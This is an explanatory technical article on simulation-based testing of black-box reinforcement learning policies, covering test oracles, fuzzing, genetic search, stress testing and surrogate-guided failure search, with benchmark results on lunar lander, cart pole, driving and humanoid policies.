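# Simulation-based testing of black-box reinforcement learning policies

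## Learned policies, simulators and what a test is

Reinforcement learning produces controllers by trial and error, without anyone specifying what to do in each situation. A learning algorithm runs the controller many times, scores each run with numbers called rewards, and adjusts the controller to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The resulting rule, which maps what the controller observes to what it does, is called a policy. Researchers have trained policies to play games, move robots and drive cars. Most real-world applications need initial training in a simulator, because training on the real machine is either infeasible or far too expensive, as Ghaffari (2024) explains in *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning*.

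The simulator is then an obvious place to test the policy as well. Developers put the policy into chosen simulated situations, let it run, and check whether it fails.

### How reward produces a policy

Gymnasium, an open-source library of training environments, includes a small two-dimensional simulator in which a spacecraft must land on a pad surrounded by uneven ground. The simulator has all the parts of a reinforcement learning problem, which theorists call a Markov decision process.

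The state is everything the simulator keeps track of, including the position of the craft, the shape of the ground and the wind. The observation is the part of the state that the policy receives. According to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* page, it consists of eight numbers: two coordinates, two velocities, the tilt of the craft, its rate of rotation, and two values that record whether each leg touches the ground. It leaves out the shape of the ground and the wind, so the policy has to land without direct information about either. The policy can take four actions: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. A transition function, here the simulated physics, takes the current state and the action and returns the next state, fifty times per simulated second.

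The reward is more intricate than "land safely". The older source code, *lunar_lander.py*, computes a score at every step that falls with distance from the pad, with speed and with tilt, and rises by 10 for each leg on the ground. The reward for the step is the change in that score, less 0.3 points if the main engine fired and 0.03 if a side engine did. On the last step the code discards this sum and substitutes −100 for a crash or a drift out of view, or +100 for coming to rest. The learning algorithm tries to maximise the total over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

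r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point of reward received 100 steps (two simulated seconds) from now counts for about 0.37 of a point received now.

The policy is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on numerical parameters. Training begins with random parameters, so at first the spacecraft tumbles. The algorithm records what happened, adjusts the parameters to make actions that led to higher reward more likely, and runs the simulator again. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, trained each of their policies for small arcade games over 200 million simulated steps. The initial parameters and the situations that come up during training depend on chance, so two training runs of the same algorithm typically produce policies that behave differently. A random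 seed, an integer that starts the computer's pseudo-random number generator, makes the random draws repeatable because the same seed gives the same sequence.

Engineers call a trained network a black box because, although they can often open the file and print every parameter, they can't tell from the parameters why the network chose an action. By contrast, the spacecraft simulator's source file also contains a landing controller that a person wrote by hand. That controller computes a target tilt from the craft's horizontal position and speed and caps it at 0.4 radians, about 22 degrees. If the craft leans, a reader can find the line of code responsible. A trained network has no such line, because its logic is learned rather than "coded", as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) puts it.

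Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. This includes a supplier's policy whose parameters the tester cannot see, and a policy whose parameters are visible but don't explain its behavior. Whether a policy is a black box therefore depends partly on its size. Corso and colleagues point out that analysts can prove properties of small networks from their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this.

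### Test cases, trajectories and oracles

Software engineers test a program by running it on selected inputs, called test cases, and comparing what it does with what it should do. The test oracle is the mechanism that decides whether the program passes. Testers of machine learning systems often lack a reliable oracle because nobody knows the correct output in advance. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) describes this "oracle problem" as a central challenge.

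With a policy there is a further difficulty. A single action is seldom right or wrong taken alone, and the damage may appear two hundred steps later. Betten and colleagues therefore define a test over a whole run. A test case x is a pair, a starting state s₀ and a key that fixes all the pseudo-random draws in the simulator:

x = (s₀, key)

Running a policy π from that test case gives a trajectory τ, the record of states s, actions a and rewards r:

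exec(x, π) = ⟨s₀, a₁, s₁, r₁, a₂, s₂, r₂, …⟩ = τ

The oracle O applies a testing criterion TC to the trajectory and returns 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure:

O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π)) ∈ {0, 1}

Many policies output probabilities over actions, and sampling from them would make the result vary from run to run. Betten and colleagues remove that variation by having the policy always take the most probable action.

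In *Gimitest*, a paper on a software tool for testing policies, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) tested the spacecraft by keeping the shape of the ground fixed and varying only the push that the craft receives at the start. The push's horizontal and vertical components are each between −1000 and 1000. One test case might be a push of (600, −800), to the right and downwards, with standard gravity, no wind and a seed of 7. The seed matters even with the ground and the push fixed, because the simulator adds a small random disturbance to the engines. Their oracle returns a failure if the craft crashes or leaves the view.

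That oracle can pass policies that never land on the pad. The simulated craft has unlimited fuel, so a policy can hover over the pad until time runs out, after 1,000 steps in Gymnasium's version, without crashing or leaving the view. A policy that sets the craft down gently a long way from the pad also passes. Corso and colleagues would call the criterion a safety property, which requires that some bad event never happens, as opposed to a liveness property, which requires that some good event eventually happens. A tester who wants the craft on the ground has to add a deadline for landing, and one who wants it on the pad has to add that requirement too, so any later claim that a policy "passed" depends on these choices.

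Fixing the seed may also fail to reproduce an episode. In the older code, a separate random number generator sets the wind's starting point once, when the simulator is created, and each episode continues the wind from where the previous one ended. Resetting the simulator with the same seed doesn't restore the wind's earlier state, so a crash in the wind might never recur. Gymnasium's version 3 draws a new wind offset at every reset and fixes another cause of non-deterministic behaviour.

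A failure must also be avoidable to count against a policy, because a crash that no sequence of actions could have prevented carries no information about the policy's quality. Betten and colleagues call a test case solvable if some sequence of actions passes it. They confirm that a test case is solvable when at least one policy in a group passes it. If every policy in the group fails, the test case may be impossible or merely very hard.

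### The proposal from Simula

Jørn Eirik Betten works on this problem as a doctoral researcher at Simula, a research laboratory in Oslo. The laboratory's news article about his work, *Unlocking the black box*, presents the most ambitious version of the proposal. Developers usually train several policies for the same task, changing settings and seeds each time, and the resulting policies do the task in different ways. According to Simula, Betten wants to use this variation among existing policies to generate difficult test cases automatically, so that developers can run new policies on them throughout development. This should give a faster and more controlled overview of how a system is changing. According to the article, the work also aims to look into the "black box" of AI behaviour and provide quantitative data for inspection.

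Simula wrote these words for general readers, and they combine two aims that need different evidence. The research paper is more modest. Its contributions concern how to select test cases that are hard, solvable and varied, and Betten and colleagues expect this to help developers notice common weaknesses earlier. A table of the situations in which a policy fails is quantitative data about a black box, but it describes only the policy's behavior. Whether anyone can infer the reasons for that behavior from the table is a separate question.

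### Three meanings of testing in the training environment

"Testing in the training environment" can refer to where the tests run, when they run, or what they are made from. A project can test in any one of these senses without the others.

Testing a policy in the simulator used to train it is convenient, because the software already exists and lets a tester control conditions that can't be controlled in reality. In the spacecraft simulator, a tester can set gravity anywhere between 0 and −12, switch on the wind, and repeat a landing thousands of times. But the simulator's errors then affect both the policy and the test. Gymnasium's documentation lists a bug in which the side thrusters change position on the craft as it tilts, which produces a torque that depends on orientation. Training could easily produce a policy that compensates for this false torque, and a test in the same simulator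 would count the compensation as good flying.

Developers can test a policy once, at the end of training, or throughout training. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), on learning to drive, the system tests after each stage of training by running every intermediate policy repeatedly in the hardest setting it has just trained on, then carries the best one forward. There is evidence that waiting until the end can be a mistake. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) tracked how far a navigation policy satisfied stated safety properties during training. That measure dropped after many successful rounds, but the success rate didn't reveal the drop and suggested that the policy had solved the task.

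However, good results in continuous testing are weaker evidence of a policy's quality once developers have used the same tests to decide which policy to keep. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates training, validation and final evaluation for this reason and warns against tuning repeatedly on the final scenarios. Changing the random seed may not be enough to make a scenario new. If developers tuned a controller on one rush-hour traffic pattern, the final evaluation needs different rush-hour patterns. Developers cannot avoid choosing between policies because, as *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) observes, training produces many high-quality policies and somebody has to pick the one to deploy.

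Tests can be built from the recorded runs, rewards, failures and earlier policies left over from training, which developers might otherwise discard. The Simula proposal uses the earlier policies. Other methods use the training log, for instance to predict which episodes are likely to end in a fault. Obtaining this material takes little extra compute because the simulations have already been run. However, it has the same gaps as the training, and Mazouni and colleagues note in their review that a method built on recorded episodes can have trouble with situations those episodes never reached.

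### Faults, failure rates, proofs and explanations

A tester who says a policy "did well in simulation" could mean several things, which the notation above helps to distinguish.

Finding a fault requires one test case x for which O(x, π) = 1. Corso and colleagues call this search falsification. The tester need not know how often the situation would arise and may deliberately search the simulator's most extreme conditions, which is ideal for debugging. If the search finds no fault, confidence in the policy may grow with the amount of searching, but the result alone does not give an estimate of how often the policy fails.

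A failure rate needs something extra, a probability distribution D over test cases:

p = Pr[O(x, π) = 1], with x drawn from D

Suppose, for illustration, that the spacecraft crashes only when the push exceeds 800 to the right and 800 downwards. If every push in the square from −1000 to 1000 is equally likely, the failure rate is 1%, because that corner takes up a tenth of the width and a tenth of the height. An efficient search could still settle in the corner and return a thousand crashes out of a thousand tests. If hard pushes are rarer than gentle ones, the same policy has a failure rate below 1%. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods also tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored. To estimate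 p, testers have to sample from D or correct for how their sampling differs from it.

Proof is stricter still, because it requires O(x, π) = 0 for every x in a stated set X, however improbable. The square contains far too many pushes to test one by one. Formal verification instead uses mathematical reasoning to cover whole regions of cases at once, which normally requires a model of the system's internals. Corso and colleagues say it can prove that failures are absent but often has difficulty scaling to large problems.

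Explanation doesn't fit the notation, since O returns only a verdict. Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Validation*, treat explainability separately from falsification and the estimation of failure probability. Mazouni and colleagues argue in their review that finding fault-revealing test cases is only the "very first step" in the feedback that engineers need. Suppose the spacecraft crashes after every hard push to the right, and in all those runs it is both drifting fast and tilting steeply when it fires the wrong engine. The policy may be responding to the drift, to the tilt, or to the two together. More crashes of the same kind won't separate these possibilities, but the tester might be able to do so with an intervention, changing the tilt reading while holding the other seven numbers fixed and checking whether the policy still fires the same engine.

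## Benchmark experiments on searching for failures

A tester who picks test cases at random needs 1/p runs on average to see the first failure, where p is the failure rate. The imaginary spacecraft policy that crashes only after a push of more than 800 to the right and 800 downwards has a failure rate of 1%, so the tester would need about 100 landings on average to see a crash. Good policies fail less often. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), Lin, Meng and Zheng describe a policy for driving a car up a hill that failed 56 times in 100,000 random tests, or about once in 1,800 runs.

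Searching for failures takes a long time when the simulator is slow. In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) tested a driving policy in CARLA, a realistic simulator, and ran about 3,500 new test cases in twelve hours. At that speed, a fault that appears once in 10,000 runs would take about a day and a half to find.

Search methods use the results of earlier runs, or knowledge of the task, to choose the next test case. Researchers have compared them mostly on small games and control problems. Simply using reward to guide the search usually beats random sampling when the policy fails fairly often, and more elaborate guidance has added little. On policies that rarely fail, several published methods needed more tests than random sampling to find failures.

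### Fuzzing the spacecraft

Fuzzing is an old software-testing technique that feeds a program large numbers of randomly altered inputs. Pang and colleagues adapted it to test policies. Their method, MDPFuzz, alters only the starting situation of a simulated run, because an alteration partway through could produce a sequence of events that would never occur.

Here is how it would work on the spacecraft, with invented numbers. The search begins with a pool of two random pushes. After a push of (100, 200) the craft lands with a total reward of 250, and after (600, −800) it lands less gracefully, with a reward of 140. The search then repeats each landing with a slightly different push and computes a sensitivity score:

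sensitivity = |r − r′| / ‖Δ‖

Here r and r′ are the two total rewards and ‖Δ‖ is the size of the change. Suppose the change is 10 units to the right. For the first push, the reward drops from 250 to 248, a sensitivity of 0.2. For the second, it drops from 140 to 90, a sensitivity of 5. The search picks pushes with probability proportional to sensitivity, so it picks the second push 96% of the time.

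Next the search alters that push at random, say to (690, −850). If the craft lands with a reward of 60, the search adds the new push to the pool because its reward is lower than the previous push's. A further alteration to (820, −870) causes a crash, which the search records as a failure. The search reached the dangerous corner without prior information about where failures occur, because the landings got worse as the pushes approached it.

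A push can also enter the pool if it leads to an unfamiliar trajectory, even one with a higher reward. Pang and colleagues call this property freshness and measure it by a probability density:

density = p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × …

The formula assumes that each state depends only on the one before it. The density of a whole trajectory can then be computed from the densities of single states and of consecutive pairs, which the search estimates by fitting Gaussian mixtures to the states it has already seen. A trajectory counts as fresh if its density is below 0.01. The idea comes from conventional fuzzers, which keep an input if it makes the program execute code that no earlier input reached.

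Pang and colleagues tested five controllers for twelve hours each, after two hours of random sampling to fill the pool. The averages over three repetitions were:

| Controller | Altered starts tried | Crashes found |
|---|---|---|
| Driving policy trained by reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 |
| Driving policy trained to imitate an expert | 3,167 | 88 |
| Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance | 161,543 | 136 |
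| Three agents covering landmarks without colliding | 531,200 | 81 |
| Two-legged walking robot | 6,602 | 124 |

The main comparison was with the same fuzzer without freshness, which found fewer crashes. There was no random baseline with an equal budget. The only indication of how random sampling would compare is that two hours of it produced a single crash of the first driving policy.

The aircraft system, a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, advises an aircraft to turn left or right when another comes too close. Its networks learned from labelled examples rather than from reward, but they control a simulated flight step by step like any other policy. Without freshness, the search found hardly any new collisions after four hours, while the full version found 37 more in the remaining eight. Pang and colleagues then labelled the collision sequences by hand with the correct manoeuvres and trained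 the networks further on them. A second twelve-hour search found 29 collisions, down from 139 in the first, and the average reward on 3,000 ordinary encounters stayed the same. The collisions were therefore useful for debugging, but the same fuzzer ran both searches, so other kinds of test might show a smaller improvement in safety.

### What the replication found

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in the original MDPFuzz code. In the landmark game, the program stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy. The simulator then overwrote that state during the run, so the pool filled with the final states of finished runs. In the walking robot, about one alteration in five left the input unchanged.

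The baseline had problems too. Code for the fuzzer without freshness existed only for the walking robot, and it computed the freshness scores before ignoring them. This wastes time, which leaves room for fewer tests when the budget is twelve hours rather than a fixed number of tests. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original comparison used this slower baseline. With the bugs fixed and a proper baseline, the fuzzer without freshness found more failures in three of the four environments they reran. The exception was driving.

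They then rewrote both fuzzers from the published description and added three environments (cart pole, the spacecraft and a taxi game) and a random baseline. Each method got 5,000 tests, so slow calculations no longer counted against it. Both fuzzers beat random testing in six of the seven environments. The simpler one always found at least as many failures as the full version, with 175% more in aircraft collision avoidance and 33% more in driving. Computing freshness also more than doubled the total running time everywhere except in driving, where the simulation itself is slow. Twenty other combinations of settings didn't rescue it, and Mazouni and Gotlieb concluded that the guidance by freshness "is not needed". (Lin and colleagues cite the replication as having verified that the strategy is effective, which is the opposite of its conclusion.)

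A possible reason is that most of the density values they observed were close to either zero or infinity. Such extremes are expected from a product of a hundred or more factors. A hundred factors of 1.5 multiply to about 4 × 10¹⁷, and a hundred factors of 0.5 to about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Such a score can hardly rank trajectories by how unusual they are. The extreme values would also explain why moving the threshold from 0.01 to 1 made little difference.

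The spacecraft was the only environment where neither fuzzer beat random testing. It was also by far the hardest one to find failures in. Its failure rate was about 0.5%, so 5,000 random tests should contain about 25 failures. Mazouni and Gotlieb mapped the failures by testing four million evenly spaced pushes. The failures formed clusters, with a dense one in the lower right corner, which should have suited a method that moves step by step towards failures. They had expected the fuzzers to outperform random testing and did not explain why the methods tied.

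### Genetic search

Some early successes came from testing policies that were easy to break. The clearest case is STARLA, a genetic search that Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) presented in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. STARLA keeps a population of whole recorded runs, combines and alters them, and carries the most promising ones into the next generation.

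To combine two runs, the search looks for a moment in each where the policy's scores for all the available actions are nearly the same as in the other run, then swaps everything that comes after. In the spacecraft simulator, it could join the first half of a landing that followed a hard push to the second half of a run that ended in a crash. Combining runs this way requires no simulation. The search also occasionally makes a small change to one state in a run and simulates what the policy does from there.

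The search prefers to keep runs with a low total reward and a high probability of failure, as estimated by a surrogate model trained partly on old training runs. It also prefers runs in which the policy's top two actions have similar probabilities, since a slight change could then lead the policy to choose a different action.

A spliced run may be impossible, so STARLA replays the final candidates in the simulator. If the policy chooses a different action from the one in the spliced run, STARLA replaces the policy's observation with the stored state and checks whether the policy then takes the planned action. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this by arguing that real sensors are noisy and that the replaced states were very similar, with at least 94% having a cosine distance below 0.25. That threshold is loose because it allows an angle of up to 41 degrees between the two state vectors and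 ignores differences in magnitude. Some of the failures may therefore depend on observations that the simulator would not have produced at that moment.

The experiments used two policies, one for balancing a pole on a moving cart and one for the hill-climbing car. With 5,441 runs each, STARLA found an average of 2,367 failures of the cart-pole policy, compared with 1,789 for random testing. With 2,948 runs each on the car policy, STARLA averaged 466 failures and random testing 390. These run counts exclude the random runs that start STARLA's search. When Zolfagharian and colleagues included them, STARLA's advantage shrank from 32% to 25% for the cart and from 19% to 11% for the car.

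These policies were weak. Under random testing, a third of the cart-pole runs and 13% of the car runs failed. STARLA raised those shares to 44% for the cart-pole and 16% for the car. That is a real improvement, but it is poor evidence of how well STARLA would work on a policy that fails once in a thousand runs. Zolfagharian and colleagues expect real policies to fail much less often than the ones they tested, and they concede that random testing might work better where simulation is fast. Their search took 89 minutes for the cart-pole and 65 for the car.

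### Policies that rarely fail

Lin and colleagues wanted to test better policies, so they accepted a policy only if it failed at least once but fewer than 500 times in 100,000 random tests. They tested one such policy in each of four environments: cart pole, the spacecraft, the hill-climbing car and a simulated humanoid that has to walk without falling. They measured success by the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions.

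They argue that reward guides a search poorly once a policy is good. On cart pole, every passing run earns exactly 500 points, however close it came to failing, so the reward can't guide a fuzzer toward failures. On the spacecraft, rewards vary, but they are also low for successful landings after gentle pushes in the middle of the range, far from the corner where the failures are. The hill-climbing car is the only benchmark where low-scoring successes surround the failures and lead a search to them.

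Prior Random Testing instead ignores reward and relies on a person's judgement about which situations are hard. For the spacecraft, these are the strongest pushes, at the edges of the range. The method then spreads its tests as widely as possible, beginning with the hard region. Suppose a setting runs from 0 to 1 and tests already exist at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The point 1 is 0.3 from the nearest test and 0.5 is only 0.2 away, so the next test goes at or very near 1 and the following one near 0.5. The method reaches edges early because an edge point has other tests on only one side. With several settings, it chooses their values one at a time, starting with the setting that has the widest gap. The car's hardest start is near the bottom of the valley with no speed, so a simple transformation moves the priority from the edges to the middle.

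The comparison included MDPFuzz and three other methods. CureFuzz is a fuzzer that replaces freshness with a "curiosity" score. The quality-diversity method sorts runs by the behaviour they produce to guide a genetic search. G-Model generates test cases with a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators. The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure.

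| Method | Cart pole | Spacecraft | Hill-climbing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

On cart pole and the spacecraft, every method except Prior Random Testing needed more tests than random sampling, though most of the differences on the spacecraft were small. On the car, MDPFuzz did far better than the other methods, as expected from the pattern of rewards. On the humanoid, Prior Random Testing's lead over CureFuzz and quality-diversity could easily be due to chance. Lin and colleagues had to switch off freshness for the humanoid because it took about nine minutes to analyse a single test.

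MDPFuzz's advantage on the car is smaller than it looks, because the average of 96 tests can't include the 2,000 random passing test cases that Lin and colleagues gave both fuzzers to start from. At the car policy's failure rate, 2,000 random runs would include at least one failure about two-thirds of the time. For the cart-pole policy, the figure is 99%. A tester who had to generate the starting cases would therefore often find a failure before fuzzing began.

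Prior Random Testing had its own advantage, as the only method given a hint about where to look. The obvious control would be to give random testing the same hint, for example by drawing pushes only from near the corners. Without that control, the results can't separate the effect of the hint from the effect of the careful spacing. The hint does seem sound, because when Lin and colleagues trained more policies with eight algorithms, large blocks of failures appeared in the predicted regions across the algorithms they tried in each environment. Isolated failures also appeared elsewhere, and only the even spread of tests could find those.

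### Searching inside a run

A tester can also look for the moments in a task when a mistake becomes fatal. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) first search the simulator for a path to the goal, without using the policy. The search tries actions one after another, and when it reaches an unsafe state, it goes back a step and tries a different action. They call a state bad if every policy that starts there is certain to end in an unsafe state. A boundary state isn't bad itself, but at least one action from it can lead to a bad state. For a spacecraft that is falling fast, the last instant at which firing the main engine still prevents a crash is a boundary state. The search finds boundary states at the points on its path where it had to back out of a dead end.

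The tester then replays the recorded actions up to a boundary state, hands control to the policy and checks whether it escapes. In other tests, the tester hands over control a few steps earlier or later, or forces every possible sequence of k actions just before the handover. With the spacecraft's four actions and k = 3, there are 64 such sequences to test for each boundary state. Tappler and colleagues applied the method to policies that play Super Mario Bros.

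However, the search found this path, and the policy might never come near it. A failure from a boundary state shows that the policy couldn't recover from that state, but a tester needs other evidence that the policy would reach it.

The search can also take a lot of computation. The spacecraft can take one of four actions fifty times a second. If a crash becomes inevitable 30 steps before impact, a plain search has to try about 4³⁰, or 10¹⁸, action sequences before it backtracks far enough. Tappler and colleagues suggest merging similar states to shorten the search.

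Randomness lengthens the search because one action can have several outcomes. To see an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c, the search must repeat the action log(1 − c)/log(1 − p) times, which is 22 times for a 10% outcome and 90% confidence. If a path contains ten such outcomes and the search repeats each action 22 times, the chance of seeing all ten is only about 35%.

Adaptive stress testing, which researchers developed for aircraft collision avoidance and which Corso and colleagues include in their survey, searches over disturbances during the run. A second learner, also trained by reinforcement learning, controls something like the wind while the policy under test flies as usual. The second learner's reward favours crashes, but also favours disturbances that are likely to occur:

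total reward = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … − penalty

xₜ is the disturbance at step t, and p is the tester's model of how likely it is. The penalty applies only if the craft survives, and is usually larger the further the craft stayed from a crash. Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the highest-scoring sequence of disturbances is the most likely one that makes the policy fail.

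Suppose the tester models the wind as an independent gust at each step, drawn from a bell curve. The craft crashes after either one gust of four standard deviations or eight consecutive gusts of one standard deviation each. Leaving out the constants, the log-probability of a gust of z standard deviations is −z²/2. The single gust scores −8 and the eight smaller ones total −4, so the second sequence is about 55 times as likely. A search for any crash might return the single violent gust, which a developer could dismiss as freak weather. The ranking depends on the wind model. Real gusts tend to persist, so a model that treats them as independent would underestimate the probability of a long, steady one.

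### What a count of failures measures

Several of these experiments rank methods by the number of failures they found. This number isn't a failure rate, since the search chose its own cases, and it is hard to interpret because hundreds of crashes could all come from one fault. For example, the pushes (820, −870) and (820.1, −870) are different test cases, so if both cause a crash, the count goes up by two. MDPFuzz tends to produce such near-duplicates. A push just outside the dangerous corner has a high sensitivity and stays in the pool, so the search keeps returning to it and recording slightly different crashes.

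Mazouni and Gotlieb checked for this by drawing two-dimensional maps that place similar failures close together. In four of their seven environments, the fuzzers and random testing found much the same range of failures. In driving and the landmark game, the fuzzers concentrated on particular clusters while random testing found a wider variety. They rightly warn against reading too much into these maps, since the driving map reduces each test from 406 numbers to two.

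Lin and colleagues measured diversity by entropy, which rises as test cases spread out more evenly. Prior Random Testing scored highest, and random testing generally came next. The quality-diversity method found many cart-pole failures but missed a group in which the cart started almost at rest at the left end of its starting range. Lin and colleagues computed entropy over all the tests, passing and failing, so it measures how widely a method searched. Two methods with the same entropy could find very different sets of faults.

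Another approach is to group failures by what they have in common. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees to separate failing runs from passing ones, with a median precision of about 99% on cart pole. One rule describes runs in which the cart is close to the right-hand end of the track and the pole leans steeply to the right. The policy moves the cart further right to keep it under the pole, and the cart runs off the end. Such a rule is more useful to a developer than a long list of individual failures, although a rule that predicts failures well may not identify their cause.

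### Oracles and relations between runs

That example also shows how much results depend on the oracle. Zolfagharian and colleagues counted a cart-pole run as a failure only if the cart left the track, so a policy could let the pole drop every time and still pass. Mazouni and Gotlieb counted either event as a failure, as did Lin and colleagues. For the spacecraft, Lin and colleagues required a safe landing on the pad, while the replication required only that the craft neither crash nor leave the view. They also used stronger pushes, up to 1,500 instead of 1,000. Failure counts from different papers are therefore not comparable, even when the environment has the same name.

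Metamorphic testing can help when there is no oracle, meaning nobody can state the right outcome in advance. The tester instead checks a relation that should hold between two runs. In the simplest form, the relation concerns single decisions. For example, a driving network should steer the same way if the tester adds rain to the camera image.

Pang and colleagues argue that this is too strict for policies, which can correct a bad decision a moment later. They took 1,000 ten-second drives and forced the steering hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames. When they did this in 1% of the frames, no drives ended in a collision. At 10%, 2.3% of the drives did, and even at 50%, only 11.5% did. An odd steering decision is therefore weak evidence of a dangerous policy.

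A relation between outcomes avoids this problem. Suppose a driving policy completes a route with a parked car at the roadside. If the tester removes the parked car and the rest of the traffic behaves as before, the same steering would still work, so the easier route must be solvable. If the policy now crashes, it has failed a test it could have passed, and the tester knows this without working out the ideal drive. Lin and colleagues cite work by Eniser and colleagues in which policies succeeded in a difficult task yet failed in an easier one. The relation can't detect faults that make a policy crash on both routes, so the tester still needs ordinary tests for those.

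## Experiments that build tests from the training process

The searches in the benchmark experiments mostly began from random situations and used the simulator only to run the policy. Developers who trained the policy themselves can also change the simulator's state in the middle of a run, and they have a record of every training episode and often dozens of other policies for the same task. Tests that use these resources have found failures with far fewer simulations than random testing. But these tests are weaker evidence that few failures remain, partly because developers tend to use the failures they find to improve the policy.

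### Control over the simulator

Many researchers train policies on old Atari games, which they run through an emulator. The emulator provides the screen image or the console's raw memory, so a tester who wants to remove a particular brick from Breakout must first work out which part of the memory represents it. In *TOYBOX*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) solved this by rewriting the games. In their versions, a tester can export the complete state of a game at any moment, edit it and resume play.

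They used this to check some common beliefs about policies that play Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A ball that gets through the wall bounces around above it and destroys many bricks quickly. Other researchers had speculated that good policies learn to dig a tunnel to get the ball there. Foley and colleagues gave two trained policies a wall with a tunnel that was complete except for one brick, and repeated the test for every brick in the wall. A policy that had learned to exploit tunnels should finish any of them quickly. But each policy kept sending the ball to the same area wherever the tunnel was. One preferred the right side of the screen, and the other, which had trained for five times as long, preferred the centre column. Foley and colleagues therefore rejected the tunnel hypothesis for these policies.

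They also launched the ball at different angles. Both policies coped well with most angles, including some they had probably never encountered in training, but neither scored any points when the ball started exactly horizontal. Breakout has no gravity, so a horizontal ball bounces between the side walls forever without reaching the bricks or the paddle, and no policy could score. A tester who can set any state can therefore create unsolvable test cases, and needs some way of recognising them.

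Rewriting a simulator takes a lot of work, and a tester can often get enough control by wrapping it instead. Most training environments have a reset function, which starts an episode, and a step function, which takes the policy's action and returns the next observation and reward. Gimitest, the tool by Gross and colleagues, runs the tester's code before and after each of these functions without changing the policy or the simulator's source code. In the spacecraft tests, code that runs just after the reset applies the chosen push. Code that runs after each step can check a safety condition or imitate a faulty sensor by altering the observation before the policy receives it.

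The wrapper can also log every state, action and reward. Logs from the spacecraft tests showed that the policy fired the left engine more often in runs chosen by fuzzing or evolutionary search than in random runs, where it relied more on the main engine. A tester could use the log to check whether a pattern of actions tends to precede crashes. Gimitest can't yet run tests in parallel, and Gross and colleagues haven't studied it with large external simulators such as CARLA, where each run is slow and good tests would save the most time.

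### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Failures become rare when a developer most wants to study them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind trained policies to keep a simulated humanoid standing. Training took about 300,000 episodes, and a typical finished policy fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester using random starting poses would need more episodes than the entire training run to have a 95% chance of seeing a single fall.

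A surrogate that predicts which poses cause falls would help, but it too needs examples of falls to learn from. Uesato and colleagues took the examples from earlier in training, when the policy was worse and fell more often. Their surrogate receives a starting pose x and a description θ of the version of the policy, such as how far training had progressed, and predicts the probability of a fall. They illustrate why this could work with a simplified case:

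f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

Here g is the difficulty of the pose and h is that version of the policy's general tendency to fall. Early versions fall often enough to learn g. The final policy's h is hard to learn because that policy rarely falls, but h multiplies the risk of every pose by the same number, so it doesn't affect which pose looks most dangerous. The argument doesn't hold if the final policy fails in completely different situations from its predecessors.

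The search draws a large batch of random starting situations, runs the policy on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats this with new batches until the policy fails. Uesato and colleagues tried it on five humanoid policies and five policies for driving a simulated car around a track. It took 5 episodes to find a failure in the typical driving policy, compared with 1,000 under random testing, and 33 in the typical humanoid policy, compared with 110,000. In total computing time, including training the surrogate, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

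The same surrogate can help estimate a failure rate, as long as the tester corrects for the biased choice of tests. Uesato and colleagues draw situations at random and accept each one with probability √f. Suppose that 1% of spacecraft pushes are hard, with f = 0.25, and the rest are easy, with f = 0.0001. The tester accepts half of the hard pushes and one in a hundred of the easy ones, so hard pushes make up about a third of the tests. To compensate, a crash after a hard push counts as 0.03 of a crash and a crash after an easy push counts as 1.5. With this correction, the humanoid estimates came within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time after 15,000 episodes, while plain random sampling needed 510,000. If the surrogate wrongly rates a situation as safe, the tester will seldom try it, and a limited number of tests will then often underestimate the failure rate.

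### INDAGO's search of the training log

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) replaced the random batches with a directed search. Its tool, INDAGO, takes the configuration of each training episode, and whether the policy failed, from the training log. It discards the earliest episodes, in which an untrained policy fails almost everywhere, and trains a small neural network on the rest to predict failure.

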